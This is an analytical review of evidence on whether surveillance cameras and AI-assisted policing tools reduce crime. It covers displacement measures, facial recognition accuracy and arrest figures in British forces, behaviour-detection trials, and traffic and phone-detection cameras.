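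The seventh study is a randomised trial at 100 commuter car parks in Washington, DC, some of which got a mixture of live and dummy cameras. Neither total crime nor car crime changed significantly, whereas the pooled studies found a 37% fall in crime in car parks. Alexandrie suggests that the Washington cameras may have failed because nobody was watching them and directing patrols, and that the older car-park studies, with their weaker designs, may have exaggerated the effect.

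Apart from Washington, the stronger designs found larger effects than the pooled studies. Priks (2024), in *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime*, puts the fall in crime at 20% to 25% in urban settings, especially for theft, compared with a pooled estimate of about 8% for cameras installed without other measures. This is surprising because stronger designs usually find smaller effects. Police often put cameras where crime is rising, so a weak comparison can hide some of the benefit. Alexandrie also notes that the newer studies cover more recent cameras, which produce sharper images. The gap may also come partly from the choice of places, since Medellín, Montevideo and central Stockholm all had plenty of street theft to prevent.

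*Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, by Feng, Ma and colleagues, examines a much larger expansion, in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Because cities may buy cameras in response to crime, the researchers used the number of camera makers already in each city to predict how densely it would install cameras. They assumed that these firms affected crime only through the cameras. That may not hold, because a city with many electronics firms may also have had more jobs and faster growth. Crime fell faster in cities with denser networks, and the fall was larger for crimes that happen in public view. People in the more heavily monitored cities were also more satisfied with the government, which matters for predictions about dissent.

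### Do cameras help police solve crimes?

Cameras that nobody watches live can still lead to a penalty if police use the recordings to identify offenders. The most direct test is whether police clear a larger share of nearby crimes once cameras are installed. Jung and Wheeler (2019), in *The effect of public surveillance cameras on crime clearance rates*, examined crimes in Dallas before and after police installed 329 cameras. Crimes close to a camera became more likely to be cleared, which in Dallas almost always meant an arrest. The gain shrank quickly with distance and was mostly limited to thefts.

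The rise was also small. Wheeler's summary on his own website, *CCTV and clearance rates paper published*, puts it at about two percentage points next to the cameras, disappearing within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). More than 15,000 thefts took place near the cameras after installation, and by the model's estimate the cameras led to fewer than 300 extra clearances, less than one per camera in over a year. Wheeler concludes that no reasonable calculation would justify the cameras by the cases they helped to solve, although the paper suggests that police could get more from cameras in better-chosen places.

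British research seems to point the other way. According to Professional Security's *CCTV evidence study*, a trade-press report on work by the criminologist Matt Ashby, police solved 55.7% of robberies when they had useful footage and 8.9% when they did not. For criminal damage, the figures were 40% and 10%. Ashby's data came from the railways, where investigators had useful footage for 29% of crimes.

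The two findings are compatible. Ashby compared cases with useful footage to cases without it, whereas Jung and Wheeler averaged over every crime near a camera, including those the camera missed or recorded too poorly to help. Ashby's comparison probably also overstates the effect of footage. Police are likely to search harder for images after a serious crime, and working harder can solve a case even without footage. Investigators may also be more likely to call footage useful when the case ended in an arrest.

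*The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (2025) compares Chicago shootings within range of cameras, gunfire sensors, or both with similar shootings outside their range. Cameras and sensors, whether alone or together, did not make police more likely to solve fatal or non-fatal shootings. Police did solve a larger share of non-fatal shootings where they had a Strategic Decision Support Center, which is meant to combine the output of several technologies for investigators. The study included these centres only as a background factor, so this link is weaker evidence than the main results. It is consistent with the Newark finding that equipment helps little unless people are organised to use what it produces.

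### Belief or penalties

If believing that a camera could get them caught is enough to deter people, it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. Or that belief may wear off as offenders notice that nothing happens to them, in which case cameras would keep working only where they are punished.

The best evidence that the belief in being watched deters crime comes from Medellín, where crime fell although operators had less time for each camera, and from San Francisco, where nobody watched live. The effects in Medellín and Stockholm did not fade during the period studied. Probable Causation's *Cameras are good!*, an economist's newspaper article calling for cameras on Houston's running trails, cites four of these cities and says that people stopped offending because they were more likely to get caught, but none of the studies shows this. Arrests did not clearly rise in Medellín, Munyo and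 Rossi could not measure them, and clearance rates in Dallas barely changed. The deterrence probably did not come from a large increase in thieves' actual risk of being caught.

People who offend despite cameras provide evidence that penalties matter. In interviews by Martin Gill and Karryn Loveday, cited by Piza and colleagues, most prisoners did not see cameras as a serious threat and worried more about whether police would respond. Prisoners who had been caught or convicted with the help of footage took cameras more seriously. Newark's first 73 cameras reduced car theft but neither of the other two crimes researchers examined, and there was no reduction in the Washington car parks.

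Prisoners are a biased sample for this purpose because cameras failed to deter them. A thief who avoids a street because of its camera never finds out that nobody was watching, so the mistaken belief can last for years, while one who steals there and gets away with it learns otherwise. The belief that someone is watching could therefore deter cautious people indefinitely but stop deterring frequent offenders, and both patterns would appear in the evidence.

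The effect of cameras also depends on the type of crime. Planned thefts fell in Medellín, Montevideo, San Francisco and central Stockholm, although the amount of live monitoring differed widely. Assault did not fall in Montevideo or Stockholm, and violence did not fall in San Francisco. Newark reduced violence when an operator could send a police car immediately, and it is uncertain whether violent crime fell in Medellín. A visible camera and a modest risk of being caught seem to be enough to reduce planned theft, but reducing violence probably requires someone to see it starting and get there.

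If that is right, adding software to existing cameras would do little about theft unless people knew about the software and feared it more than an ordinary camera. It could do more about violence, but only where officers were free to respond. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning existing cameras to get software, dedicated patrol cars, both or neither. Newark's trial compared only the last two.

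## Whether crime moves elsewhere

A fall in theft near a camera is worth less if the thieves now steal a few streets away, which is called displacement. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a US Department of Justice guide for police, says that police never check for displacement in most of their crime prevention projects, and that officers may not mind much if the crime has left their jurisdiction. Researchers check for it more often, but mostly in the streets next to the cameras.

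### Five ways of moving

Guerette distinguishes five forms of displacement. The table illustrates each with pickpockets, mostly using examples from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022). The figures come from a review by Guerette and Kate Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The evaluators checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times.

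| What changes | Example | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | from a train station to a busy bus station | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | from picking pockets to shoplifting | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | from students to elderly people | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | from stealing unnoticed to distracting the victim | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | from patrolled hours to later in the night | 31 | 36% | 16% |
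| All forms | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette concludes that displacement is the exception and that diffusion is at least as likely. But that balance depends on the results for place, which make up nearly half of the checks. For the other four forms combined, evaluators found displacement in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. This difference may be exaggerated, since evaluators are probably more likely to look for a change of method or time when they already suspect one. The percentages are also based on evaluators' conclusions rather than numbers of crimes, so a trivial shift counts the same as a complete one. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a summary from a British centre for security research, says that far less is known about the other forms than about place, and calls this an important gap for crimes like terrorism, in which the choice of target and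 method matters a great deal.

How readily people move depends on why they offend. Drug offenders told Martin Gill and Karryn Loveday that they easily avoided detection by working in cameras' blind spots. By contrast, Piza and colleagues write that a customer who quarrels in a bar is unlikely to leave the area and attack a stranger instead. People who offend for money are more likely to move than others, so the planned thefts that cameras reduce most are also among the crimes most likely to reappear elsewhere.

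Displacement can still leave a city better off. If cameras prevent 100 crimes on one street and 50 new ones appear nearby, the city has 50 fewer crimes. Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, for example when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when they do more, for example when offenders turn to more vulnerable victims.

### The weighted displacement quotient

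Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a simple measure of displacement by place, the weighted displacement quotient. It needs crime counts before and after the measure in a target area (A), a surrounding buffer (B) and a control area (C) that the measure should not affect:

quotient = (B after / C after − B before / C before) ÷ (A after / C after − A before / C before)

The second bracket is the change in the target area relative to the control area, and is negative if the measure worked. The first bracket is the same calculation for the buffer. If both areas improved, the quotient is positive, which indicates diffusion. If the target area improved and the buffer got worse, the quotient is negative, which indicates displacement. According to Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, a quotient above 1 means the buffer gained more than the target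 area, and one below −1 means the harm in the buffer outweighed the gain in the target area. These readings hold only if the target area improved, because otherwise the signs reverse.

The quotient varied by type of call in the Newark trial, which gave some cameras their own operator and patrol cars. The buffer extended about one block, or 90 metres, beyond what each group of cameras could see. For calls about violence during patrol hours, the quotient is (48/34 − 41/21) ÷ (25/34 − 40/21) = −0.54 ÷ −1.17 = 0.46. For disorder, it is (203/48 − 72/22) ÷ (45/48 − 40/22) = 0.96 ÷ −0.88 = −1.09. The table gives three other results from the trial.

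| Calls to police | Target | Buffer | Control | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, patrol hours | 40 to 25 | 41 to 48 | 21 to 34 | 0.46 |
| Violence, whole days with patrols | 107 to 74 | 106 to 127 | 72 to 84 | −0.06 |
| Disorder, patrol hours | 40 to 45 | 72 to 203 | 22 to 48 | −1.09 |
| Disorder, full 11 weeks | 273 to 210 | 423 to 342 | 183 to 195 | 1.34 |
| Drugs, whole days after the trial | 80 to 38 | 87 to 77 | 42 to 28 | −1.24 |

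Violence calls in the buffer rose by 17% during patrol hours, but this counts as diffusion because they rose by 62% in the control area. Drug calls in the buffer fell, but by less than in the control area, so that result counts as displacement.

Comparing the buffer with a control area is sensible, but the result then depends on a third set of numbers, which may be small. If the control area had recorded 24 calls about violence instead of 34, the quotient would have dropped from 0.46 to just below zero. Even before reviewers widen the range, their method for estimating chance variation puts violence in the buffer between 64% lower and 43% higher than the control area's trend would predict. Those data are compatible with substantial diffusion, substantial displacement or neither.

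The disorder results are odder. During patrol hours, about a tenth of the week, calls from the buffer nearly tripled, from 72 to 203. Over the full 11 weeks, including those hours, they fell from 423 to 342. So calls outside patrol hours must have dropped from 351 to 139, a far steeper fall than in the target or control areas. Displacement alone can hardly explain that, and a counting error is possible.

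Piza and colleagues suggest that the disorder result for patrol hours may be benign displacement, in which violence falls and disorder rises slightly. They estimate that calls about disorder in the target area and buffer together rose by three in patrol hours and fell by 189 over the full 11 weeks.

Cahill calls the quotient a descriptive measure that can show that displacement occurred but not its absolute size. Wheeler and Ratcliffe later proposed a replacement, the weighted displacement difference, which includes a test of statistical significance. Esri's *Weighted Displacement Difference Tool Reference* describes a version for police analysts who use the company's mapping software.

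### What camera studies find nearby

The 2009 review of 44 camera evaluations was inconclusive on displacement and diffusion, according to Campbell Collaboration's *Closed circuit television (CCTV) as a crime prevention tool* (2024). The second edition of Ratcliffe's guide reports that six of 50 studies in the 2019 review found displacement and 15 found diffusion, which leaves at least 29 that found neither. Most of the seven randomised or natural experiments reviewed by Alexandrie also found neither, and the researchers in Medellín and Montevideo saw no displacement to nearby areas. Waples, Gill and Fisher's *Does CCTV displace crime?* (2009) used maps to look for displacement in Britain's national evaluation of CCTV and found it only infrequently, and not evenly across types of offence.

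These studies are good evidence that cameras do not push all the crime they prevent into the next street, but weaker evidence that little crime moves. In Newark, even a buffer with more than 40 calls had too few to tell a large shift from none, and evaluators who find no significant change in such a small sample will usually report no displacement.

### Ecuador's national network

A much larger study did find displacement. In *Essays in the Economics of Crime*, Rodriguez-Martinez (2026) evaluated Ecuador's police camera network in work with Patricio Dominguez. The national emergency service installed 4,730 cameras between January 2012 and August 2019, which came to cover about 30% of the country's urban area. It has roughly a thousand employees whose only job is to watch them. Officials chose high-crime areas, but the exact spot depended on factors such as a suitable pole and a good internet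 connection.

The study divided the areas around the cameras into blocks 100 metres square and used 447,000 property crimes reported between 2014 and 2019. It compared blocks at various distances from a camera with blocks more than 500 metres away.

| Distance from the camera | Change in reported property crime |
|---|---|
| Same block | 33% fall |
| Up to 100 metres | 27% fall |
| 100 to 200 metres | 15% fall |
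| 200 to 300 metres | 4% fall |
| 300 to 400 metres | 10% rise |
| 400 to 500 metres | 31% rise |

Crime fell within 300 metres of the cameras, which is as far as they can see, and rose between 300 and 500 metres away. Across the whole 500-metre area it fell by about 12%, or nearly 6,000 crimes a year. In percentage terms, the outer rise looks larger than it was, because those blocks had little crime to begin with. A block that later got a camera had about one reported crime a year, while a block 400 to 500 metres away had less than one a decade. Working back from the study's averages, the cameras prevented about 620 crimes a month within 300 metres, and about 140 more crimes a month took place between 300 and 500 metres away. Between a fifth and a quarter of the prevented crime therefore reappeared within a few streets.

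Smaller studies probably missed this displacement mainly because of how far the crime moved. An evaluator in Ecuador who used Newark's one-block buffer would have seen crime fall by 27% just outside the camera blocks and called it diffusion. The Medellín study used squares more than 300 metres from a camera as its comparison, and 300 metres is where the rise in Ecuador begins. If thieves in Medellín moved as far, the study counted their crimes in the comparison area and overstated the 19% fall.

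The shift was also too thinly spread to detect in a single city. At 400 to 500 metres, it amounted to about one extra crime per block every 38 years, which was detectable only because the study covered 418,000 blocks. The rise at that distance grew from about 17% in the first year to 70% after eight years. The evaluations in the 2019 review lasted about 17 months on average, so most would have ended before much of the shift took place.

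The evidence from Ecuador also calls for caution, because the blocks far from cameras were probably much quieter than those near them, and busy and quiet places can follow different trends. The table would look much the same if crime was spreading outwards for some other reason, such as new shops or housing. The study also used emergency calls to measure crime. Calls about property crime fell by 9% in the camera blocks but did not rise significantly between 300 and 500 metres away. That counts against displacement, although locations are recorded less exactly for calls than for reported crimes.

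The estimate of how much crime moved could instead be too low. The rise in crime was largest in the outermost ring, so it may well have continued past 500 metres into the comparison area. If it did, crime fell by less than 12% overall.

The result also depends on how close together the cameras were. Around the 984 cameras that never had another within 500 metres, crime fell by about 8% inside 300 metres and rose by about 11% between 300 and 500 metres. The outer ring is quieter but nearly twice as large, so by a rough calculation the two changes cancel out. Most of the net reduction came from places with several cameras. Those places were also busier, so camera density may not be the cause, but the pattern is consistent with a lone camera being easier to avoid than a cluster.

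### When few unwatched places remain

Even with 4,730 cameras, about 70% of Ecuador's urban area was out of view, and a thief could often avoid the cameras by walking a few hundred metres. AI monitoring could make this much harder, because moving to another street does not hide a person whom software recognises on every camera. Displacement to other places and diffusion of benefits should then both shrink, because few unwatched streets would remain.

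Near-total camera coverage would not necessarily eliminate all the displaced crime. Crime within range of Ecuador's cameras fell by about 20%, and between a fifth and a quarter of that fall was probably crime that moved out of range. With near-total coverage, offenders would have to give up, take the risk or change something other than the place. They could cover their faces, use stolen number plates, work indoors or turn to online fraud. People who fear monitoring of their lawful activity can also switch to other channels, such as private search or messaging tools.

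No camera study covers a situation where offenders cannot move elsewhere. The nearest evidence is in Guerette's table, which includes 49 checks for whether offenders changed their method in response to prevention measures of all kinds. They did so in 22% of the checks, but they could usually also move somewhere else. Without that option, offenders might change method more often, though nobody has measured how much more.

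Evaluators can also easily mistake a change of method for a fall in crime. If street robbers turn to phone fraud, robbery figures fall while fraud rises in a different set of statistics. The quotient measures only movement between places, so it misses this change. To detect it, evaluators would need to record fraud, the use of stolen number plates and thefts out of public view from well before the system was switched on.

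## Police systems in which software does the watching

Newark's camera operators detected fewer incidents each time the city gave them more screens. Software can watch every screen at once, and police forces now use it to look for wanted faces, suspicious movements and stolen cars. The accuracy of its alerts, the arrests they lead to and its effect on crime have to be measured separately, and police forces publish far more about the arrests than about the effect on crime.

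### How live facial recognition works

In live facial recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost films people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the similarity score passes a set threshold, nearby officers get an alert, check the match and decide whether to stop the person.

The National Physical Laboratory (2026), which tests these systems for British police, measures accuracy with two rates. The detection rate is the share of watchlisted passers-by the software correctly flags. The false match rate is the share of other passers-by it wrongly flags. Raising the match threshold lowers both rates, so a force that wants fewer false matches has to miss more people on the watchlist.

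### Why rare targets produce false alarms

If 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are wanted, and the software detects 90% of those 20, it finds 18. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 99,980.

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
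| 1 in 100 | 18 | about 1,000 | 2% |

A good face-matching system can do better than the top row. The bottom row is closer to software that classifies behaviour, such as fighting or loitering, and has no photograph to match. A system that is right about 99% of innocent people can be wrong in 98% of its alerts. If 2,000 of the 100,000 people were doing what the software detects, the same error rate would give 1,800 true alerts and about 980 false ones. Behaviour detection therefore makes more sense where the behaviour is common.

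The middle row matches the national limit for British police, which Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives as fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. A force could meet that limit and still stop several innocent people for each wanted person.

University of Essex researchers observed six early trials of police facial recognition in London and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The Metropolitan Police attacked the findings, although it had commissioned the study.

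### London's alerts and arrests

False alerts are now rare in London. The table compares a year of figures from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) with totals for 295 deployments from its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lists every deployment.

| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | about 4.65 million |
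| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | about 3,100 | about 3,100 |

These figures are counts of faces, so someone who walks past five times is counted five times. The 2026 deployments produced 2,878 alerts, of which 0.6% were confirmed as false. Officers could not confirm whether about 50 others were correct. Even if all of those were also wrong, the software would have wrongly flagged about one face in 70,000, far below the national limit.

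Just over half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. About 310 led to some other outcome, and roughly 1,070, more than a third, led to no action. Many of the people in the no-action cases were probably on the watchlist because of court restrictions, which they were obeying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

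The Metropolitan Police counts such checks as a benefit and says that the people arrested might otherwise have stayed at large. The civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that the force scanned more than three million people in a year, and that most of those it flagged were not the serious wanted criminals the public might imagine. The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about whether stopping people who turn out to be obeying the law is part of the police's job, and whether scanning everyone else harms them.

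They also disagree about the ten false alerts in the 2025 report, eight of which involved black people. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If the share was 40%, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 80 times, and if it was half, about once in 18 times. The 2025 result is therefore hard to attribute to chance unless the cameras were mostly in places where around half of passers-by were black, or the watchlist made false matches with black people more likely.

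In 2026 a court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition complies with human rights law. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* also cites about 80% public support, and reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. About a third of the arrests had therefore not led to a charge or caution, though some cases may still have been open.

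Other forces arrested far fewer people per face scanned. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). At the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many scans would have led to about 160 arrests. The trial produced only one false match, so accuracy was not the obvious problem. Essex Police made 57 arrests from 353,000 faces after restarting its system in April 2026, according to a supplier's figure in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. That is about one arrest per 6,200 faces, half London's rate. The number of arrests evidently depends heavily on who is on the watchlist and where police park the camera van.

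### Wanted people whom the cameras miss

Alert counts leave out wanted people who walked past undetected. To count these misses, researchers have to know who is in the crowd. Essex Police commissioned two such tests of the software it buys from Corsight, and their results differed widely.

Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the National Physical Laboratory measured an 89% detection rate for Corsight's software. The laboratory used the same footage as in its earlier test of the software that London uses. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford, and the software recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. Essex Police notes that both studies found the surroundings affected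 detection. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to Essex streets in 2025, since the test used the vans the force was deploying. If so, police missed about one wanted person for each one they found.

The software was also better at recognising black men than people in other groups, a difference that was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in the National Physical Laboratory's. Neither study found that the software wrongly flagged one group more than another. Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. The force stresses that innocent people are unlikely to trigger an alert, while critics point out that a wanted black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted white man.

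False matches also increase with the size of the watchlist. With 1,800 photographs, the software wrongly flagged about one person in 57,000, and with 18,000 it wrongly flagged one in 5,700, because each face was compared with ten times as many photographs. If that pattern continued, a list of 1.8 million would produce a false match for about one passer-by in 57. London's low rate of false alerts came from a watchlist of fewer than 20,000, so it is weak evidence about a system that looks for millions of people.

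### Has crime fallen?

For six months from October 2025, police in Croydon, south London, used live facial recognition cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at two points on the high street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert from 470,000 faces, and a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the same period a year earlier.

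The 10.5% fall was not measured against a comparison area, and police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Police had also used facial recognition there before, so the earlier year included some of it too. The cameras were on only when officers were present. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests come to about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. Any large effect would have to come from taking prolific offenders off the street or from people fearing the cameras even when they were off.

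The force's deployment record is a rough test of whether wanted people began to avoid North End, Croydon's main shopping street. Police ran 30 deployments there between January and mid-October 2026. They made 3.4 arrests per 10,000 faces from January to March, 4.2 from April to June and 4.1 from July onwards. If wanted people had learned to stay away, the rate should have fallen. Police draw up a new watchlist for each deployment, so better lists could have hidden some avoidance, but the figures show no sign of it. Arrest rates cannot show whether other people committed fewer crimes there.

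The Cambridge researchers did study crime in Essex, and Big Brother Watch, which opposes the deployments, says they found no noticeable effect during or after them. That result would be unsurprising, since a van that visits a town for a few hours gives a burglar little reason to change his plans for the week.

The most favourable evidence comes from the United States, where police mostly use facial recognition after a crime, to identify people in recordings. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, compares 268 cities between 1997 and 2020, using a difference-in-differences analysis based on when police in different cities adopted the software. Homicide and other serious violence fell in cities that adopted it, relative to the others, and the relative fall was larger for early adopters. The study found no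 increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence.

A plausible explanation is that the software helps police identify violent offenders, who then go to prison or start to fear being recognised. However, a department that buys facial recognition early probably also buys other equipment and hires analysts, and a comparison of whole cities cannot easily separate the effects of each. The result also seems large for a tool that police use in only some investigations. In Dallas, public cameras barely raised clearance rates. The study justifies stronger tests of facial recognition as an investigative tool, but it provides little evidence about live scanning of crowds.

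### Software that classifies behaviour

France ran the largest public trial of behaviour detection. A 2023 law passed for the Paris Olympics let police and transport operators use software to look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, people entering closed areas, vehicles going the wrong way, dense crowds, falls and fires. The law barred facial recognition. The software alerted staff, who decided what to do.

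The official evaluation committee reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied widely with the type of event, the location and the camera position. It did fairly well at detecting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way, where a line on the image largely defines the event. It did worse with crowds and much worse with fires and falls. For abandoned objects, the national railway company received 270 alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff. The software cannot tell from the image whether a bag's owner will be back in two minutes or has left it for good.

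The committee assessed whether the alerts were correct and whether operators found them useful. It did not test whether crime fell, and could hardly have done so, because most of the events it studied were hazards, not crimes. The French parliament voted to extend the trial in 2025, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the transport bill that contained it. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

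German police have tested software that looks for movements such as punches and kicks. Mannheim has worked on it with the Fraunhofer research institute since 2018, and Hamburg tested it on a square near its main station in 2023. The software analyses people as moving stick figures and does not identify them. Officers check each alert and decide whether to send a patrol. Both cities ran the pilots to develop the software, not to measure whether violence fell.

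This matters because quick detection ought to help most with violence, as Newark's trial with dedicated patrol cars suggested. But fights are rare compared with people hugging, dancing or running for a tram, so the software falls near the bottom row of the invented example. A useful trial would randomly choose which camera areas get the software, and count assault injuries treated in hospital as well as police reports.

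### Plate readers, crime centres and alerts to officers' phones

Software can read number plates more easily than faces, and can check them against a list of stolen cars. Police have used plate readers long enough for researchers to test directly whether they deter crime. In *License plate reader (LPR) police patrols in crime hot spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly assigned patrols with plate readers to some of 30 crime hot spots in two neighbouring parts of Virginia. They detected no fall in car crime or in crime generally. But there were only a few patrols, and drivers could not easily tell that the police cars carried readers.

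Fixed networks such as Flock's are much denser, and they keep records of where cars have been, which police can search later. Their makers' claims are mostly about solved cases. Flock published a study in 2024 suggesting that its cameras help to solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who had overseen the study then told the news site 404 Media that he had concerns about it. Even if the figure is correct, it does not show how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras, or how many crimes the cameras prevented.

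Real-time crime centres bring such feeds together. Chicago began opening its Strategic Decision Support Centers in 2017, putting analysts, camera feeds, gunfire sensors and crime forecasts in one room in each police district. *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (2019), a RAND study by John Hollywood and colleagues, linked the centres to falls in crime of 3% to 17%, depending on the offence. The city opened its first centres in its most violent districts just after an exceptionally violent year, 2016, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The centres also combine people and equipment, so their results can't be credited to software alone.

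New Orleans went further than London by sending live face alerts to officers' phones. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, ran the system on its own network of more than 200 cameras and that the alerts had played a part in dozens of arrests. The police chief had suspended the automatic alerts the month before, amid doubts about whether they complied with a city ordinance restricting facial recognition. The alerts would have been a better test of deterrence than London's because they ran continuously, but nobody had set up a comparison, and much of the public did not know the alerts existed.

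### From the operators to the officers

Software has removed the limit on how many faces police can check, since no team of officers could compare 4.65 million faces with a list of some 18,000 people. But in London, the limit is now the officers available on the street. The Metropolitan Police switches on even its fixed cameras only when officers are there to respond. An average deployment in 2026 lasted about five hours, scanned about 16,000 faces and produced ten alerts and five arrests. Officers waiting beside the camera can handle that rate of about two alerts an hour.

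The force could scan far more people by leaving the cameras on, but it would have to take officers from other work to respond to the alerts. With too few officers, many alerts would probably lead to no action, as in Newark. The threshold also keeps the number of alerts manageable. The police's chief scientific adviser told Essex Police that lowering its threshold from 55 to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%. If both figures are percentage points, then in the example of 100,000 passers-by the change would find, on average, about a third of one extra wanted person and add 230 false alerts.

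A false alert takes less time than an arrest. Officers in London spent under five minutes with each person they stopped by mistake. Even so, at five minutes each, the thousand false alerts from the hypothetical behaviour classifier would take one officer 83 hours, more than two working weeks. The same classifier would produce 18 true alerts.

Expansion will test this limit. The home secretary announced in January 2026 that the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales would rise fivefold to 50, and Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police plans to bring the technology to Soho and the West End. So far the number of faces scanned per arrest has stayed the same as scanning has grown. If it rises as police move to quieter places and less serious suspects, each extra arrest will take more officer time.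 Garbett, a London Assembly member who wants the force to stop using the technology, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that without published costs the force cannot prove its claim that the technology achieves more than other policing would. She is right that the claim can't be proved without them, but their absence is not evidence that the technology is poor value.

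Officers' time limits a system much less if it stores sightings, because nobody has to respond immediately. Police in London delete the biometric data of people who do not match their watchlist, but a plate-reader network keeps a record that an investigator can search weeks later. Officers' time then limits only how many people police pursue, and the record also covers the people they never pursue.

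## Compliance under monitoring at work, on the road and by social score

A face recognition alert achieves little until an officer stops someone, but a traffic camera system can read a number plate, look up the owner and send a fine by post with no one at the roadside. Traffic enforcement is therefore the best place to see what happens when a penalty follows detection almost automatically. Employers have used similar methods on their staff, China on debtors, and Iran on women who go out without a headscarf, with very different results.

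### Drivers who brake for the camera

A 2010 Cochrane review covered 35 studies of speed cameras. Compared with roads without cameras, average speeds fell by 1% to 15%, and the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 14% to 65%. Crashes near the cameras fell by 8% to 49%. The reviewers found no randomised trials and thought the studies too different for their results to be averaged. As with street cameras, installing speed cameras after an unusually bad year probably exaggerates their measured effect.

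Many drivers brake for a camera and speed up once they are past it. In a 2017 study of fixed cameras in Britain, the economist Cheng Keat Tang found that accidents fell by 17% to 39% within 500 metres of a camera, with signs of a rise beyond about 1.5 kilometres. Thieves in Ecuador seem to have moved a few hundred metres to get out of view, a distance a driver can cover in seconds.

Average-speed cameras time each car between two points, which makes it harder for drivers to escape detection by braking only near a camera. Alena Høye, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, pooled the evidence in 2014 and found 20% fewer crashes with fixed cameras and 30% fewer with average-speed cameras. New South Wales, Australia, began testing average-speed cameras on cars in 2025. On a 16-kilometre stretch of the Hume Highway, the share of light vehicles speeding fell by just over a third, from one in 138 in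 May to one in 214 in July, according to the state government's *Nothing average about speed reduction camera trial as speeding rates nearly halved*.

### Cameras that look inside the car

In December 2019, NSW began using cameras that photograph drivers through the windscreen. Software picks out images that seem to show someone holding a phone, and a person checks them before the state issues a fine. For the first three months, drivers got only warning letters. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *NSW’s smartphone-detecting traffic cams go live this weekend*, the motoring site Carsales and The Echo's *Mobile and seatbelt cameras now look both ways* (2026).

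| Period | Consequence for the driver | Share using a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, first half of 2019 | none | about 1 in 85 |
| First week of December 2019 | warning letter | 1 in 234 |
| Early camera enforcement | not specified | up to 1 in 400 |
| 2025 | fine and licence points | about 1 in 1,200 |

Drivers' phone use fell by two thirds from the early enforcement rate, the comparison the transport department uses, and by 93% from the pilot rate. The 93% figure may be too high, because the pilot could have used different roads or counted offences differently. About two thirds of the fall since the pilot had happened by the first week of December 2019, before any driver faced a camera fine.

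South Australia had a similar experience. The Premier of South Australia's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras* put detections at about 1,300 drivers a day when the cameras started in June 2024. After three months of warning letters, the figure was about 350. After six months of fines, it was about 180, a total fall of 86%. Roughly 85% of the improvement therefore came before fines began. The warnings may have worked because drivers knew that fines were coming, so these figures don't show that letters alone would have kept phone use down.

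Some South Australian drivers kept using their phones at the wheel after camera fines began. The state issued 46,476 fines in six months, and a superintendent quoted in South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection camera fines six month update* called the number of repeat offenders disappointing.

All these rates come from roads with cameras, and neither state published a comparison with roads that had none. Drivers could be putting the phone down near the camera and picking it up again afterwards, or holding it out of the camera's view. Avoiding the cameras is harder in NSW, where some are moved around on trailers and, at least at the 2019 launch, had no warning signs.

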